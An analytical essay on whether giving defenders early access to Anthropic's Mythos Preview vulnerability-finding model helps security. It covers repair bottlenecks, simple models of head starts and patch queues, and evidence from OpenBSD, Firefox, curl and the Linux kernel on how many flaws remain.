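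The increase in vulnerabilities found is large but hard to interpret. Among 21 notable organizations, the count of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic's usage credits also began paying for searches in those months, so the increase could reflect the extra money as well as the model. Separating the two effects would require running Mythos Preview and an older model over the same code at the same cost, and Epoch AI knew of no public test of discovery that was hard enough for this.

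The closest thing to such a test was a scan of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. The result suggests that those tools were already very good, but it cannot show how Mythos Preview would do on less thoroughly searched code. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in finding flaws is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

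Fort's experiment gives similar evidence about exploits. The FreeBSD attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the overflow had room for only about 300. Mythos Preview split the attack across 15 separate requests. None of the small models proposed this. Several proposed other ways around the limit, but Fort did not test them.

Fort argues that this matters little for defense, because defenders need reliable discovery and patching far more often than complete exploits. But that argument also supports restricting access. If public models already do much of the searching, and Mythos Preview adds the ability to write exploits, then withholding it denies attackers the part they need most, while most defenders lose relatively little. They do lose something, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves someone from checking it by hand. The remaining dispute is whether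 restriction prevents more harm than it causes, which depends on how long attackers would lack comparable exploit skills.

### The queue

Adam Shostack, who writes about designing secure systems, accepts that AI has greatly accelerated the search for flaws, but he argues in *Vulnerability Finding*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, that repair has not kept up. Anthropic likewise said in its May update on Glasswing that progress is now limited by checking, disclosing and patching flaws. By then, open-source maintainers had patched fewer than a hundred of the flaws it had reported. Shostack's objection is to the premise that fixes reach users in time, so it would hold even if Mythos Preview were as good as Anthropic believes.

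(One of Shostack's figures needs care. He calculates a "true positive rate" of about 17% by dividing the 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic expected to confirm by all 23,019 candidates. But 16,817 of those candidates were ones the model itself had rated medium, and a real flaw of medium severity is not a false alarm. Measured against the other 6,202, the expected rate is about 63%.)

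Pesoli and colleagues explain the bottleneck with what they call "bugonomics", the economics of finding, proving and fixing flaws. They divide the cost of a search campaign into five parts:

$$C_{total} = C_G + C_V + C_I + C_R + C_T$$

Here $C_G$ is the cost of generating candidate reports, $C_V$ of checking that they are real and new, $C_I$ of showing what an attacker could do with them, $C_R$ of preparing patches and tests, and $C_T$ of the maintainers' work in reviewing and shipping the fix. Language models have made generating candidate reports cheap. Anthropic spent under $20,000 to get several dozen findings in OpenBSD, or at most about $400 to $800 each if there were between 24 and 48 of them. Much of the remaining cost is skilled people's time.

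Earlier in 2026, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports on Firefox made with Opus 4.6, 22 of which were real vulnerabilities. Neither company published the cost, so Pesoli and colleagues use plausible figures rather than measurements. If an expert spends between half an hour and two hours on each report, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking all 112 costs between $5,600 and $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per real vulnerability. If running the model cost between $5,000 and $20,000, that adds $227 to $909 per real vulnerability. On these figures, checking could easily cost more than searching, even before anyone writes a patch. A cheaper model may also increase the cost of each real finding if it produces more reports and a smaller share of them are right.

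Maintainers are limited by time as much as by money. Suppose a project's maintainers can check and repair ten flaws a week, and already receive ten good reports a week. They then get early access to a model that finds 1,000 flaws. After twelve weeks they have repaired 120 flaws, as many as they would have without the model, and most of the 1,000 are still unrepaired. Early access has helped only if the model enabled them to repair more dangerous flaws than they otherwise would have.

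Handling vulnerability reports is hardest on volunteer maintainers. A plausible report can require them to work out what unfamiliar code does, reproduce the problem, check which versions it affects and coordinate a release, often on nights and weekends. Shostack notes that every change also risks introducing a new mistake. He therefore puts more weight on designs that limit the damage from any one flaw, such as dividing a network into small segments and giving each program only the permissions it needs.

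Pesoli and colleagues also question how many break-ins better software would prevent. They cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 20% of breaches, and Mandiant's, in which the share was 33% of cases where investigators could identify the method. Attackers use whatever works most easily, and using a stolen password is often easier than exploiting a vulnerability. This evidence weakens the premise that attackers depend on software flaws, although a fifth to a third of break-ins is still a great many.

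Supporters of early access have a good reply to the objection about the queue. If repair is slow, maintainers need more time before attackers get the model, and an access window provides it. In the example above, attackers who got the model on the same day as the maintainers could immediately start using any of the 1,000 flaws. With a twelve-week head start, the maintainers would at least have closed the 120 they judged most dangerous. A model that proves its findings with working exploits can also shorten the queue by reducing the time people spend checking them.

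Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, including the 271 that Mythos Preview had found for one release. Its engineers had connected the model to their existing fuzzing systems and built a process to generate test cases, remove duplicates, track each bug and check each patch. Few open-source projects have the staff for that. Pesoli and colleagues want the companies that depend on such projects to run the searches, pay for the checking, and send maintainers a tested patch with each report. They would judge a campaign by how many fixes maintainers accept per hour they spend, rather than how many flaws the model finds.

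## A simple model of when a head start helps

The number of flaws that defenders repair is a poor measure of how much a head start helps, because it ignores how many of those flaws attackers would also find and how long users take to install the fixes. A short formula accounts for both and makes it easier to see what supporters and critics of early access disagree about. Its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates for any real software.

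### What attackers have left

Suppose existing software contains $N$ serious flaws, and attackers get a strong model when the access window closes. Let $a$ be the share of the flaws that they would then find. Let $d$ be the share of those flaws that defenders have found first, which is the overlap. Let $p$ be the share of defenders' finds that have a fix installed on a typical system by that time. Attackers are left with

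$$N \times a \times (1 - d \times p)$$

With $N$ = 1,000 and $a$ = 0.5, attackers would have 500 flaws to use if defenders repaired none. How much a head start reduces that number depends heavily on $d$ and $p$.

| Case | $d$ | $p$ | Flaws left for attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large overlap, fast repair | 0.8 | 0.9 | 140 |
| Small overlap, fast repair | 0.3 | 0.9 | 365 |
| Large overlap, slow repair | 0.8 | 0.12 | 452 |

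With slow repair, defenders have found 400 of the attackers' 500 flaws but closed only 48. Finding the other 100 would only reduce the attackers' remaining flaws from 452 to 440. Raising $p$ to 0.5 instead would reduce them to 300. A low $p$ is plausible so soon after a large search. A diagram on the Shostack + Friends Blog shows Anthropic's May figures narrowing from 23,019 finds to 88 advisories, although many of those finds were unconfirmed.

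The formula treats $p$ as the same for every flaw. Defenders who can tell which flaws attackers will want and fix those first would do better than the formula predicts.

A longer window changes the result by raising $d$ and $p$, since defenders have more time to search, patch and update. Defenders would also make repairs if everyone got the model on the same day, so the benefit of a head start is only the repairs they complete before attackers can use the model.

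The number of flaws also doesn't determine the number of break-ins. One flaw in a popular program can matter more than a hundred in obscure ones, and an exploit that relies on several flaws fails if defenders repair any one of them. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, and found no single answer to which side AI will help. The formula leaves out many of these arguments, such as the attacker's freedom to choose when to strike.

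### Adding new flaws

So far $N$ has been fixed, but programmers keep adding flaws. Let $S$ be the stock, $\lambda$ the number of new flaws each month and $r$ the monthly rate at which defenders remove existing ones. The stock then changes according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \lambda - rS$$

The stock settles at $\lambda / r$, where removals exactly match the inflow. With ten new flaws a month and a removal rate of 0.01, that level is 1,000. Now suppose a new model raises the removal rate to 0.2. Starting from 1,000, the stock after $t$ months is

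$$S(t) = 50 + 950\,e^{-0.2t}$$

It falls to about 336 after six months and 136 after twelve, and eventually settles at 50.

If defenders keep using the model, the stock of flaws approaches 50 with or without a head start, but a head start reduces the number left when attackers get access. That number is 1,000 with no head start, 336 with six months and 136 with twelve. The first six months therefore remove 664 flaws and the next six only 200. A developer that loses the same amount from each month of delay will eventually find that another month isn't worth it.

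The improvement also lasts only while the work continues. If the removal rate fell back to 0.01 after a year, perhaps because free credits ran out, the stock would rise from 136 to about 234 over the following year and keep rising toward 1,000.

Reducing the inflow of new flaws also has a permanent effect. If developers used the AI model to catch half of them before release, the stock would settle at 25 instead of 50. Provos (2026), in *The Day After the Zero-Days*, argues that faster patching cannot keep up with AI-driven discovery, and favors designing software so that whole classes of bug become irrelevant. Mozilla's adoption of Rust is an example.

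The constant removal rate is the least realistic part of the equation. A rate of 0.2 means an initial pace of 200 repairs a month, which few teams could manage. Some flaws also take far longer to repair than others. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 flaws from OSS-Fuzz and found "heavy-tailed" patching times, meaning that very long delays are much more common than a constant rate would predict. A real stock would probably shrink quickly at first, as maintainers fixed the easy flaws, and then more slowly than the equation suggests.

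### When a published fix does harm

A fix can also reveal a flaw that attackers would otherwise never have found. The formula does not include this risk to everyone who has not yet installed the fix.

Let $q$ be the share of defenders' finds with a published fix, so that $q - p$ is the share with a fix that a typical system still lacks. Suppose that defenders are equally likely to find the flaws attackers would miss, and that attackers can turn every published fix into an exploit. Publication then gives attackers an additional

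$$N \times (1 - a) \times d \times (q - p)$$

flaws. In the slow-repair case, let maintainers publish fixes for half of what defenders found, so $q$ = 0.5. Attackers gain 152 flaws that they would have missed, which brings their total from 452 to 604. They would have had only 500 if defenders had never searched.

The search reduces the total only if

$$\frac{p}{q} > 1 - a$$

For a head start to help, the share of published fixes that users have installed must be larger than the share of flaws attackers would have missed. With $a$ = 0.5, users must have installed more than half of the published fixes. If attackers would have found only one flaw in ten, users must have installed more than nine-tenths.

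This condition is much easier to meet if attackers cannot readily turn fixes into exploits. If they can do so for only one fix in ten, the required share drops from 50% to about 9%. This is a reason to withhold a model that is good at writing exploits, even from attackers who could find plenty of flaws without it, because users can install fixes while attackers are still slow to turn them into exploits. When the window ends, any system that is still out of date becomes much easier to attack.

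Published records suggest that exploitation after a fix is common. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) compared dates for 455 exploited flaws. The evidence of a patch came before the evidence of exploitation for 307 flaws and after it for 59, and the order was unclear for the other 89. But the exploitation date is often the day a catalog listed the flaw, so attacks may have begun earlier. The dates also cannot show whether attackers learned of a flaw from its fix.

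Users often have little chance to react. In the dataset behind *PoCEvolve* (2026), 97.1% of flaws were patched before public disclosure, with a median gap of 18 days. During that time, attackers who watch code changes can see the fix, but most users have no warning. Keeping the source code secret does not prevent this, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a compiled program, as *CyberBinGym* (2026) explains. The fix may also have to pass through other companies before it reaches users. *Aftershock* (2026) examined 201 cases in which a Linux kernel fix reached a version of Android late, and 39% took more than 30 days.

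### Where the two sides disagree

Most of the arguments about Project Glasswing concern one of these quantities.

| Quantity | The disagreement |
|---|---|
| $a$, the share of flaws attackers would find | Anthropic expects Mythos-class models to increase it. Fort thinks cheap models can already find many flaws, which would make repairs more urgent and restriction less useful. |
| $d$, the overlap | Holley expects it to be nearly complete. Schneier and Lie expect gaps in unusual software. |
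| $p$, installed fixes | Pesoli and colleagues and Shostack expect it to stay low. Supporters of a head start hope that a longer window will raise it. |
| $\lambda$, the inflow | Provos wants to reduce it through design. Holley warns that AI-written code could make new flaws harder to find. |
| The length of the window | Anthropic and Ee and Kraprayoon expect months of useful delay. OpenAI doubts that any one company can control it. |

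OpenAI's proposal would probably raise both $d$ and $p$, because more people would search for flaws and repair them, but it could also shorten the window by letting attackers into the program. The formula does not determine which effect is larger, but it does show that a wider program needs to improve repairs, because new members who only report more flaws to the same overworked maintainers would raise $d$ but not $p$.

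### Why equal progress can help attackers first

The best-known mathematical treatment of this contest is much older than Glasswing. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws. They measure effort so that one unit yields one expected discovery. If attackers spend $A$ units and defenders spend $D$, attackers can expect to acquire this many zero-days:

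$$E[\text{zero-days}] = \min(N,A) \times \frac{N-\min(N,D)}{N}$$

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that each side finds flaws independently of the other, that nobody adds new flaws, and that the number of flaws a side finds grows in proportion to its effort until none are left. They also count a flaw as harmless once a defender has found it. Until either side has found every flaw, their result matches the simple formula with $a = A/N$, $d = D/N$ and $p = 1$.

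With 1,000 flaws and 100 units of effort on each side, attackers have 90 zero-days. At 500 units each they have 250, and at 900 they are back to 90. Equal progress helps attackers until each side can find half the flaws, and helps defenders after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

A head start could get defenders through the dangerous middle range of effort before attackers reach it. Suppose a new model raises effective effort from 100 units to 500. If both sides get it together, attackers go from 90 zero-days to 250. If only defenders get it, attackers drop to 50. If defenders then reach 900 units by the time attackers reach 500, attackers will still have only 50. But this use of the formula goes beyond what Garfinkel and Dafoe showed, because their model covers a single round and doesn't include time. They expected the general pattern to hold over more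 rounds but had not explored the question in depth.

They did conclude that defenders gain if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which automated tools might cause, so AI could reduce attackers' early advantage.

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, accept the reasoning for companies such as Google, which spend heavily on security and can adopt new tools quickly, but doubt that it applies to what they call trailing-edge organizations, which run old software, employ few security staff and install patches late. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying updates within two weeks. Such a business would gain the long-run advantage that Garfinkel and Dafoe predict for defenders only when it installed the fixes.

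### A model with the window in it

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to modeling a restricted access program. In the paper, an AI company gives defenders its new model immediately, and attackers get it $W$ weeks later. Attackers must either find a flaw and write an exploit, or work backward from a patch. Defenders must find the flaw, then write, test and release a patch, which users take about nine more weeks to install everywhere. Each side attempts one step a week, and a better model makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

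At the estimated success rates, a window can change which side finishes first. If both sides use Mythos Preview, attackers need about seven weeks on average to prepare an exploit for a given flaw, while defenders need about ten to release a patch. Attackers with only Opus 4.6 need almost twelve weeks. In the full model, this difference makes attacks about 23% less frequent than under a simultaneous release. But giving both sides steadily better models makes attacks more frequent and leaves defenders hardly better off.

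Landolt and colleagues varied their estimates and found early access for defenders to be the best policy in 80% to 95% of trials, depending on which AI model was replacing which. For Mythos Preview, the best early-access period was typically 12 weeks when attackers and defenders competed over one flaw and 24 weeks when they competed over two.

These window lengths are not reliable forecasts. The model handles at most three flaws at once, and the success rates came from five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1. The researchers had no measurement of what delay costs an AI company, so they chose a cost from the range in which the decision was not trivial. The high percentages partly reflect that choice.

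Surprisingly, attackers' skill at working backward from patches made little difference to the results. That may be because attackers in this model have 48 weeks and only a few flaws to look for, so they would usually find each one anyway. This corresponds to $a$ close to 1 in the simple formula, where attackers learn almost nothing new from a published fix. Real software has many flaws that attackers would never have found, so the model probably understates the harm from late updates. Skill at writing and testing patches mattered most, which supports the critics' emphasis on repair even though the model favors a head start.

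### When reports arrive faster than repairs

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, replaces the constant removal rate with a queue. Programmers keep adding flaws to a hidden pool, defenders discover some of them, and the discoveries wait for a team that can repair only so many at a time. AI multiplies the speed of discovery by a factor $k$. The queue starts to grow when $k$ exceeds

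$$k_{crit} = \frac{\text{repairs the team can make per month}}{\text{valid reports per month without AI}}$$

Suppose a pool of 1,000 flaws gains ten a month, and defenders discover ten a month and can repair 20, so the critical factor is 2. An AI tool that makes discovery ten times faster produces 100 reports a month at first. The rate falls as the pool empties, but the queue still grows for 22 months, peaks at about 580 reports, and clears seven and a half years after the tool arrives. If the team could repair 40 a month, the queue would clear in a little over two years.

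After six months, the team that repairs 20 flaws a month has reduced the total number of unrepaired flaws only from 1,000 to 940. The stock equation, with its removal rate of 0.2, gave 336. Finding flaws faster would not reduce the total below 940, because the team is already repairing as many as it can.

Overload may make matters worse. Faghani assumes that a team with too many reports gets worse at sorting them, so dangerous flaws wait behind minor ones. In Faghani's simulation of attacks spreading through a network of 260 connected systems, faster discovery leads to more damage.

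That last result is a weak argument against early access, because Faghani's equations count only discovered flaws as a danger. In the model, a flaw that nobody has reported cannot lead to a break-in, so finding it can only raise the risk. In reality, attackers find flaws themselves, and they learn nothing from a private report to a maintainer. The simulation also uses invented data, as Faghani acknowledges. The limit on repair still holds despite these problems.

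In the network that Faghani tested most closely, where a few systems have many connections, doubling repair capacity gave a risk score of 0.66, compared with 0.83 for dividing the network into segments and 0.62 for doing both. For this network, the published results do not support Faghani's further conclusion that segmentation can reduce the spread of an attack more effectively than faster repair. On these figures, someone planning an access window should prioritize extra repair capacity.

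### When attacks feed on themselves

In the simple formula, a flaw is either available to attackers or not. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) also considers how many attackers each flaw draws. In its main model, a branching process, each attacker working on a flaw attracts others, exploits it once and leaves. Defenders have to discover a flaw before they can repair it, and they repair flaws in the order they discovered them.

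The average number of exploits per flaw is finite only if attacker numbers grow more slowly than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and their spare repair capacity (the rate at which they can repair flaws minus the rate at which flaws come in for repair). Otherwise, the few flaws that stay open for an unusually long time attract so many attackers that the average is infinite, though most flaws may still be exploited only a few times.

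Cosandal and colleagues model a case in which defenders start just ahead and AI then doubles both sides' abilities. Their formula also gives results for two cases they did not report: one in which only defenders improve, as in an access window, and one in which AI also makes each attacker finish twice as fast.

| Case | Growth in attackers | Discovery rate | Spare repair capacity | Average exploits per flaw |
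|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| AI doubles both sides' abilities | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | No limit |
| AI doubles only defenders' abilities | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.20 | About 0.9 |
| AI doubles both sides' abilities, and attackers finish twice as fast | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | About 6.6 |

Doubling both sides' abilities looks disastrous because Cosandal and colleagues double the rate at which attackers arrive but not the rate at which they finish and leave, so the number of attackers grows more than three times as fast. If attackers also work twice as fast, the average falls from 34 to about 6.6, and equal progress helps defenders. The model therefore shows that equal progress can be dangerous, but not that it usually is. The more worrying case is harder to dismiss if attackers can reuse or sell an exploit, because they would not leave after one attack.

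The large improvement when only defenders have AI supports giving them a head start, but it applies only once the system has had time to settle. A short head start might end before defenders get close to that improvement. Attackers may also lose interest in a flaw, as they do in a second version of the model, and the average can then stay finite even when defenders are slow.

Cosandal and colleagues find that, for a fixed defensive budget, the average is lowest when the discovery rate equals spare repair capacity. In their example, spare repair capacity is below the discovery rate before AI, so extra money should go to repair first. After AI doubles both the discovery rate and total repair capacity, the discovery rate is the lower of the two.

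## Is the stock limited, and can it be drained?

People who hope to drain the stock of flaws are making three claims: that a program nobody changes has a limited number of them, that a good tool can find most of them, and that the total keeps falling even as programmers add new code. People often defend one of these claims with evidence for another.

The claim about unchanged code is true almost by definition, except that a new kind of attack can turn lines everyone considered harmless into vulnerabilities. The other two claims are questions of fact, and security researchers were arguing about them two decades before AI models could search code.

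### Do reports dry up?

If a program's flaws are running out, the remaining ones should be harder to find, and reports should become rarer. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla looked for that decline in ICAT, a US government index of published vulnerabilities. The study covered 1,678 flaws in programs with at least 20 entries each.

Software changes with every version, so Rescorla treated each release as a separate program with a fixed set of flaws, and counted the flaws found in each quarter after its release. Four releases had enough flaws for this analysis and shared few of them: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None showed a statistically significant decline in the number found per quarter. Rescorla then grouped flaws by the year in which they first appeared. From 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

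Pooling all the data did produce a downward curve, but pooling exaggerates any decline, because nobody could yet have found five-year-old flaws in a program released in 2001. Even with that exaggeration, half of the flaws would still have been undiscovered after about two and a half years (2.8 according to the fitted curve). High-severity flaws ran out slightly more slowly than the rest. Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, and suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to installing fixes faster.

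Rescorla did not detect a decline, but there may still have been one. Three of the four releases had downward slopes, as did all four yearly groups, but most of the slopes were too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Two of the releases had been out for only about three years. Rescorla also had no measure of how hard people were searching, and reports can stay steady while the flaws run out if more people are looking for them.

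In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter repeated the test on OpenBSD, which was more likely to show a decline because its developers had long put security first. If its flaws were not becoming rarer, those in other software probably weren't either. Because ICAT often failed to list the older versions that a flaw affected, Ozment and Schechter traced each flaw through OpenBSD's record of code changes to the release that introduced it.

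The study covered 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005. Of these, 87 were already in the code when the period began. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Only one of the seven statistical models tried fitted the data. By its estimate, the expected gap between reports grew from about 20 days to about 42, and people had found 67.6% of the old flaws, which would leave roughly 42 of 129 undiscovered.

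The decline was slow. Finding the first half of the old flaws took at least 2.6 years, and the downward trend became statistically significant only in the sixth year. This may help explain why Rescorla found no decline in three years of FreeBSD and Red Hat reports. Ozment's earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had estimated that the decline began sooner and was steeper, but the larger dataset did not support this.

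Ozment and Schechter could not measure effort either, so people may have lost interest in the older code. Mythos Preview's discovery in 2026 of a 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw also casts doubt on the 67.6% figure. The flaw must have entered the code near the start of their study, and nobody reported it during the study or for two decades afterwards. Their percentage is best read as the share of flaws that people could find with the methods of the time.

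Other guesses about the size of the stock were very different. The technology blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) suggested a rule of thumb of one serious security bug per 3,000 lines of typical commercial code. OpenBSD had about ten million lines in 1998, so the rule gives about 3,400 serious flaws, about 26 times as many as the statistical model implied. That figure is probably too high for OpenBSD, because its code was better than typical and its developers had just finished a long security audit, but the two estimates are still far apart.

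### Sparse or dense

In 2014, Bruce Schneier put the disagreement more simply by asking whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Removing one clearly improves a program that has six but makes no detectable difference to one that has 6,000. Dan Geer, then head of security at In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, thought vulnerabilities were sparse enough to buy up. In a speech that Kill Screen republished, he proposed that the US government offer ten times any rival's price for every vulnerability on the market and make them all public, which would empty its adversaries' arsenals along with its own.

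Errata Security's *vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) gave a third answer, that intensive work can make flaws rare in a particular program, such as the Chrome browser, but the world has a vast amount of other code and keeps changing it. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) was more pessimistic, arguing that any modern software in use always has more undiscovered flaws. Geer later moved closer to Errata Security's position in an essay for the Hoover Institution, which cited the OpenBSD study as proof that stable code under stable management can become free of vulnerabilities over time. The essay blamed rapid change for much of the remaining problem.

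The third answer fits the evidence best, and it means that "are flaws sparse?" has to be asked one program at a time. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, borrowed two ways of answering it from biologists who count frogs. In capture-recapture, they catch and mark some frogs, release them, and later catch a second batch. If the first catch is $n_1$, the second is $n_2$, and $m$ of the second batch have marks, the estimated population is

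$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

If someone catches, marks and releases 41 frogs, then later catches 62 and finds that six are marked, the pond holds an estimated 424 frogs, or about 377 with a standard correction for small samples. To estimate the number of vulnerabilities in software this way, two teams would search the same code separately and compare their lists.

The other method, removal-capture, needs two equally thorough hunts, with the first catch taken out of the pond:

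$$N = \frac{n_1^2}{n_1 - n_2}$$

Removing 78 frogs from a pond and then catching 57 more with the same effort suggests that the pond held about 290 at the start. Ordinary patching resembles this method because each fix removes a flaw. If the same effort keeps finding the same number of flaws, the stock is too large for the fixes to reduce it noticeably.

Both methods assume that every flaw is equally easy to find, but some are much harder to find than others. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws that any search will find, and 900 hard ones that each have a 1% chance of being found in any one search. Two teams would find about 109 each, with about 100 in common. Capture-recapture would put the total at 119, when the true number is 1,000. Removal-capture would give the same wrong answer, because the second search would find only about nine more flaws.

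A search can therefore appear to have found nearly all of a program's flaws when it has only run out of those it is good at finding, as happens with fuzzers. A stronger tool would then find hundreds more. It is also possible to conclude wrongly that many flaws remain. *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, which Aggarwal and Singh wrote for the bug-bounty company HackerOne, uses removal-capture to argue that flaws are dense. In its example, an AI system finds 800 flaws and then 720 more, which implies a total of 8,000. But Aggarwal and Singh made up both numbers, so the example only illustrates what dense flaws would look like and doesn't show that any real program has them.

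### Firefox: 22, then 271

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 searched about 6,000 of Firefox's C++ files over two weeks and found 22 vulnerabilities. Fourteen were high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in 2025. Even after that search, many vulnerabilities remained. Mythos Preview later found 271 more, some of them up to 20 years old. Mozilla rated 180 of these high, 80 moderate and 11 low.

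Opus 4.6 had clearly not drained Firefox of bugs, but the twelvefold increase from 22 to 271 overstates how much more Mythos Preview found. The 22 were separate entries in Mozilla's security advisories, while the 271 are individual defects. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that the advisory for the release has only 41 entries, three of which bundle many memory errors together. Counted by entry, the increase was from 22 to at most 41, which is too low a measure because so many of Mythos Preview's finds are inside the bundles.

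Mozilla had changed its search method as well as the model. Its new system gave each virtual machine one file to examine and required the model to prove each suspected flaw with a test case. Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* reports that the system produced fewer than 15 false positives in total. Opus 4.6 might have found many of the 271 flaws with the same system and budget, but Mozilla has not published a comparison that would show whether it could.

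Davi Ottenheimer, who runs a security consultancy and considers the alarm about Mythos Preview to be marketing, tried something similar with two cheaper Anthropic models. According to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026), they found eight vulnerabilities in two minutes for 75 cents, and two of the eight matched flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Ottenheimer presents this as evidence that the restricted model is nothing special. It could also mean that the stock is harder to drain, because if any of the other six were real and still unfixed, Mythos Preview had missed flaws that much weaker models could find.

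Removal-capture cannot estimate how many flaws remain in Firefox from these two hunts. The first found 22 flaws and the second found 271, and the formula turns those counts into a total of about minus two flaws because the second hunt was so much stronger. A useful estimate would need Mythos Preview to search the same code again with the same effort.

Mozilla's monthly totals could provide a rougher test. The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose* reports 76 security fixes in March, itself a record, and 423 in April. A new, stronger tool should produce a jump like this whether flaws are sparse or dense, so the totals for the next several months matter more. If Mythos Preview found most of the flaws, the monthly total should fall well below 76 even though Mozilla keeps searching. If flaws are dense, it should stay high for as long as Mozilla pays for the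 search.

Figures from other software makers were still rising after April. Together, the 21 organizations Epoch AI tracked exceeded their 2025 figures by more in May than in April. Microsoft's monthly patch releases covered 169 vulnerabilities in April, 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July, according to WeLiveSecurity, a news site run by the security company ESET. These figures show no sign of depletion, but such an early sign would be surprising. More teams were starting to search more products each month, and the June total included several hundred flaws that were not Microsoft's own.

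### Curl: one

A small number of finds may mean that the code has few flaws or that the search was weak. For example, after a flaw called Heartbleed in the encryption library OpenSSL caused a worldwide scare in 2014, the project tripled its monthly code changes, and by the end of 2016 its developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. OpenSSL's record looked worse because people had started looking, even though the code was getting safer.

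Several AI tools, by contrast, had already searched curl when Mythos Preview found a single low-severity vulnerability in it, so curl is the closest thing to a repeat search of the same code. But Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, never got to use the model. In a post excerpted on bubbles.town, he says he signed a contract for access, waited for weeks, and was then offered a scan run by someone else. If that scan was much smaller than Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, it could have missed a lot.

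A separate AI scan strengthens the case for scarcity. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that 41 of the scan's 45 findings were real problems, but so trivial that the curl project might stop taking part if this kept up. Most were theoretical mistakes that no user had ever run into. A weak search would tend to find nothing or raise false alarms. This scan was evidently able to find mistakes in curl, but they were minor, as we would expect if the program's stock of vulnerabilities were nearly drained.

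Curl still has vulnerabilities to find, though. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, describes the security reports reaching the project since about March as "high quality chaos", after years of worthless AI-written ones. People were still sending in good reports in the same spring that Mythos Preview found almost nothing. Few programs resemble curl, which is small compared with a browser and has maintainers who have spent years making it more secure because it runs almost everywhere.

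### The Linux kernel: 300, 600, 1,000

The strongest evidence that a large stock remains comes from the kernel. At the Black Hat security conference in 2026, Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University described how he and his undergraduate students had searched it with OpenAI's GPT models. Their benchmark was the *Washington Post*'s report that Mythos Preview had found 479 vulnerabilities in the kernel.

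According to WeLiveSecurity's account of the talk, the team first found around 300 with earlier-generation GPT models. They attributed the difference to the workflow around Mythos Preview, the sequence of steps that determines what a model examines and how it checks it. The count rose to about 600 when they built similar workflows around three GPT models, and to about 1,000 after they trained the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities.

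If the two counts are comparable, Mythos Preview had found fewer than half of the flaws that university students could find with older models and better methods. The result also supports Fort's argument that the system around a model matters as much as the model. A search can become much more productive without a new model, so defenders trying to drain the stock can't be sure that discoveries will slow during a long gap between model releases.

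The figure of 1,000 is little help in estimating how many flaws the kernel has in total. It rose by about 300 and then by about 400, with no sign of slowing, but each step used a stronger method, so the removal-capture formula fails here for the same reason as with Firefox. WeLiveSecurity does not say how many of the flaws were severe or how many were also among Mythos Preview's 479. The team could not write reports as fast as the models found flaws, so the kernel's maintainers cannot have confirmed them all, and some may be duplicates or false alarms.

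### How much is left?

By one estimate, Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, has found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. If that is right, no future model will find as many old flaws in that code as Mythos Preview did. But a program that started with 1,000 severe flaws would still have 200 to 300, more than enough for an attacker who needs only one or two.

The estimate is a judgment rather than a calculation. One reason for it is that most of these projects had never been searched with AI, so the easy flaws were still there for Mythos Preview to find, and its huge totals don't necessarily mean that later searches will find as many. The other is that severe flaws are usually simple. Writing an exploit can be extremely hard, but most flaws are easy to spot for someone who is looking for them in the right code. This is true of most memory errors and of most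 flaws that let a visitor's text reach a database as a command. Fort's experiment fits this reasoning, since all eight models he tested recognized the FreeBSD overflow when shown the right function.

Three kinds of flaw are probable exceptions:

- Use-after-free errors, in which a program goes on using a piece of memory after giving it up. The two steps may be in files that have nothing obvious to do with each other.
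- Race conditions, in which two operations go wrong only if they happen in an unlucky order. Reading the code seldom reveals them.
- Weaknesses in cryptographic protocols, where it is least clear how much better future models could become.

The first two are common in browsers and operating system kernels, which are among the targets skilled attackers value most. The estimate is therefore less convincing for that software than for ordinary applications. The kernel results also suggest this, unless most of the students' extra finds prove to be minor.

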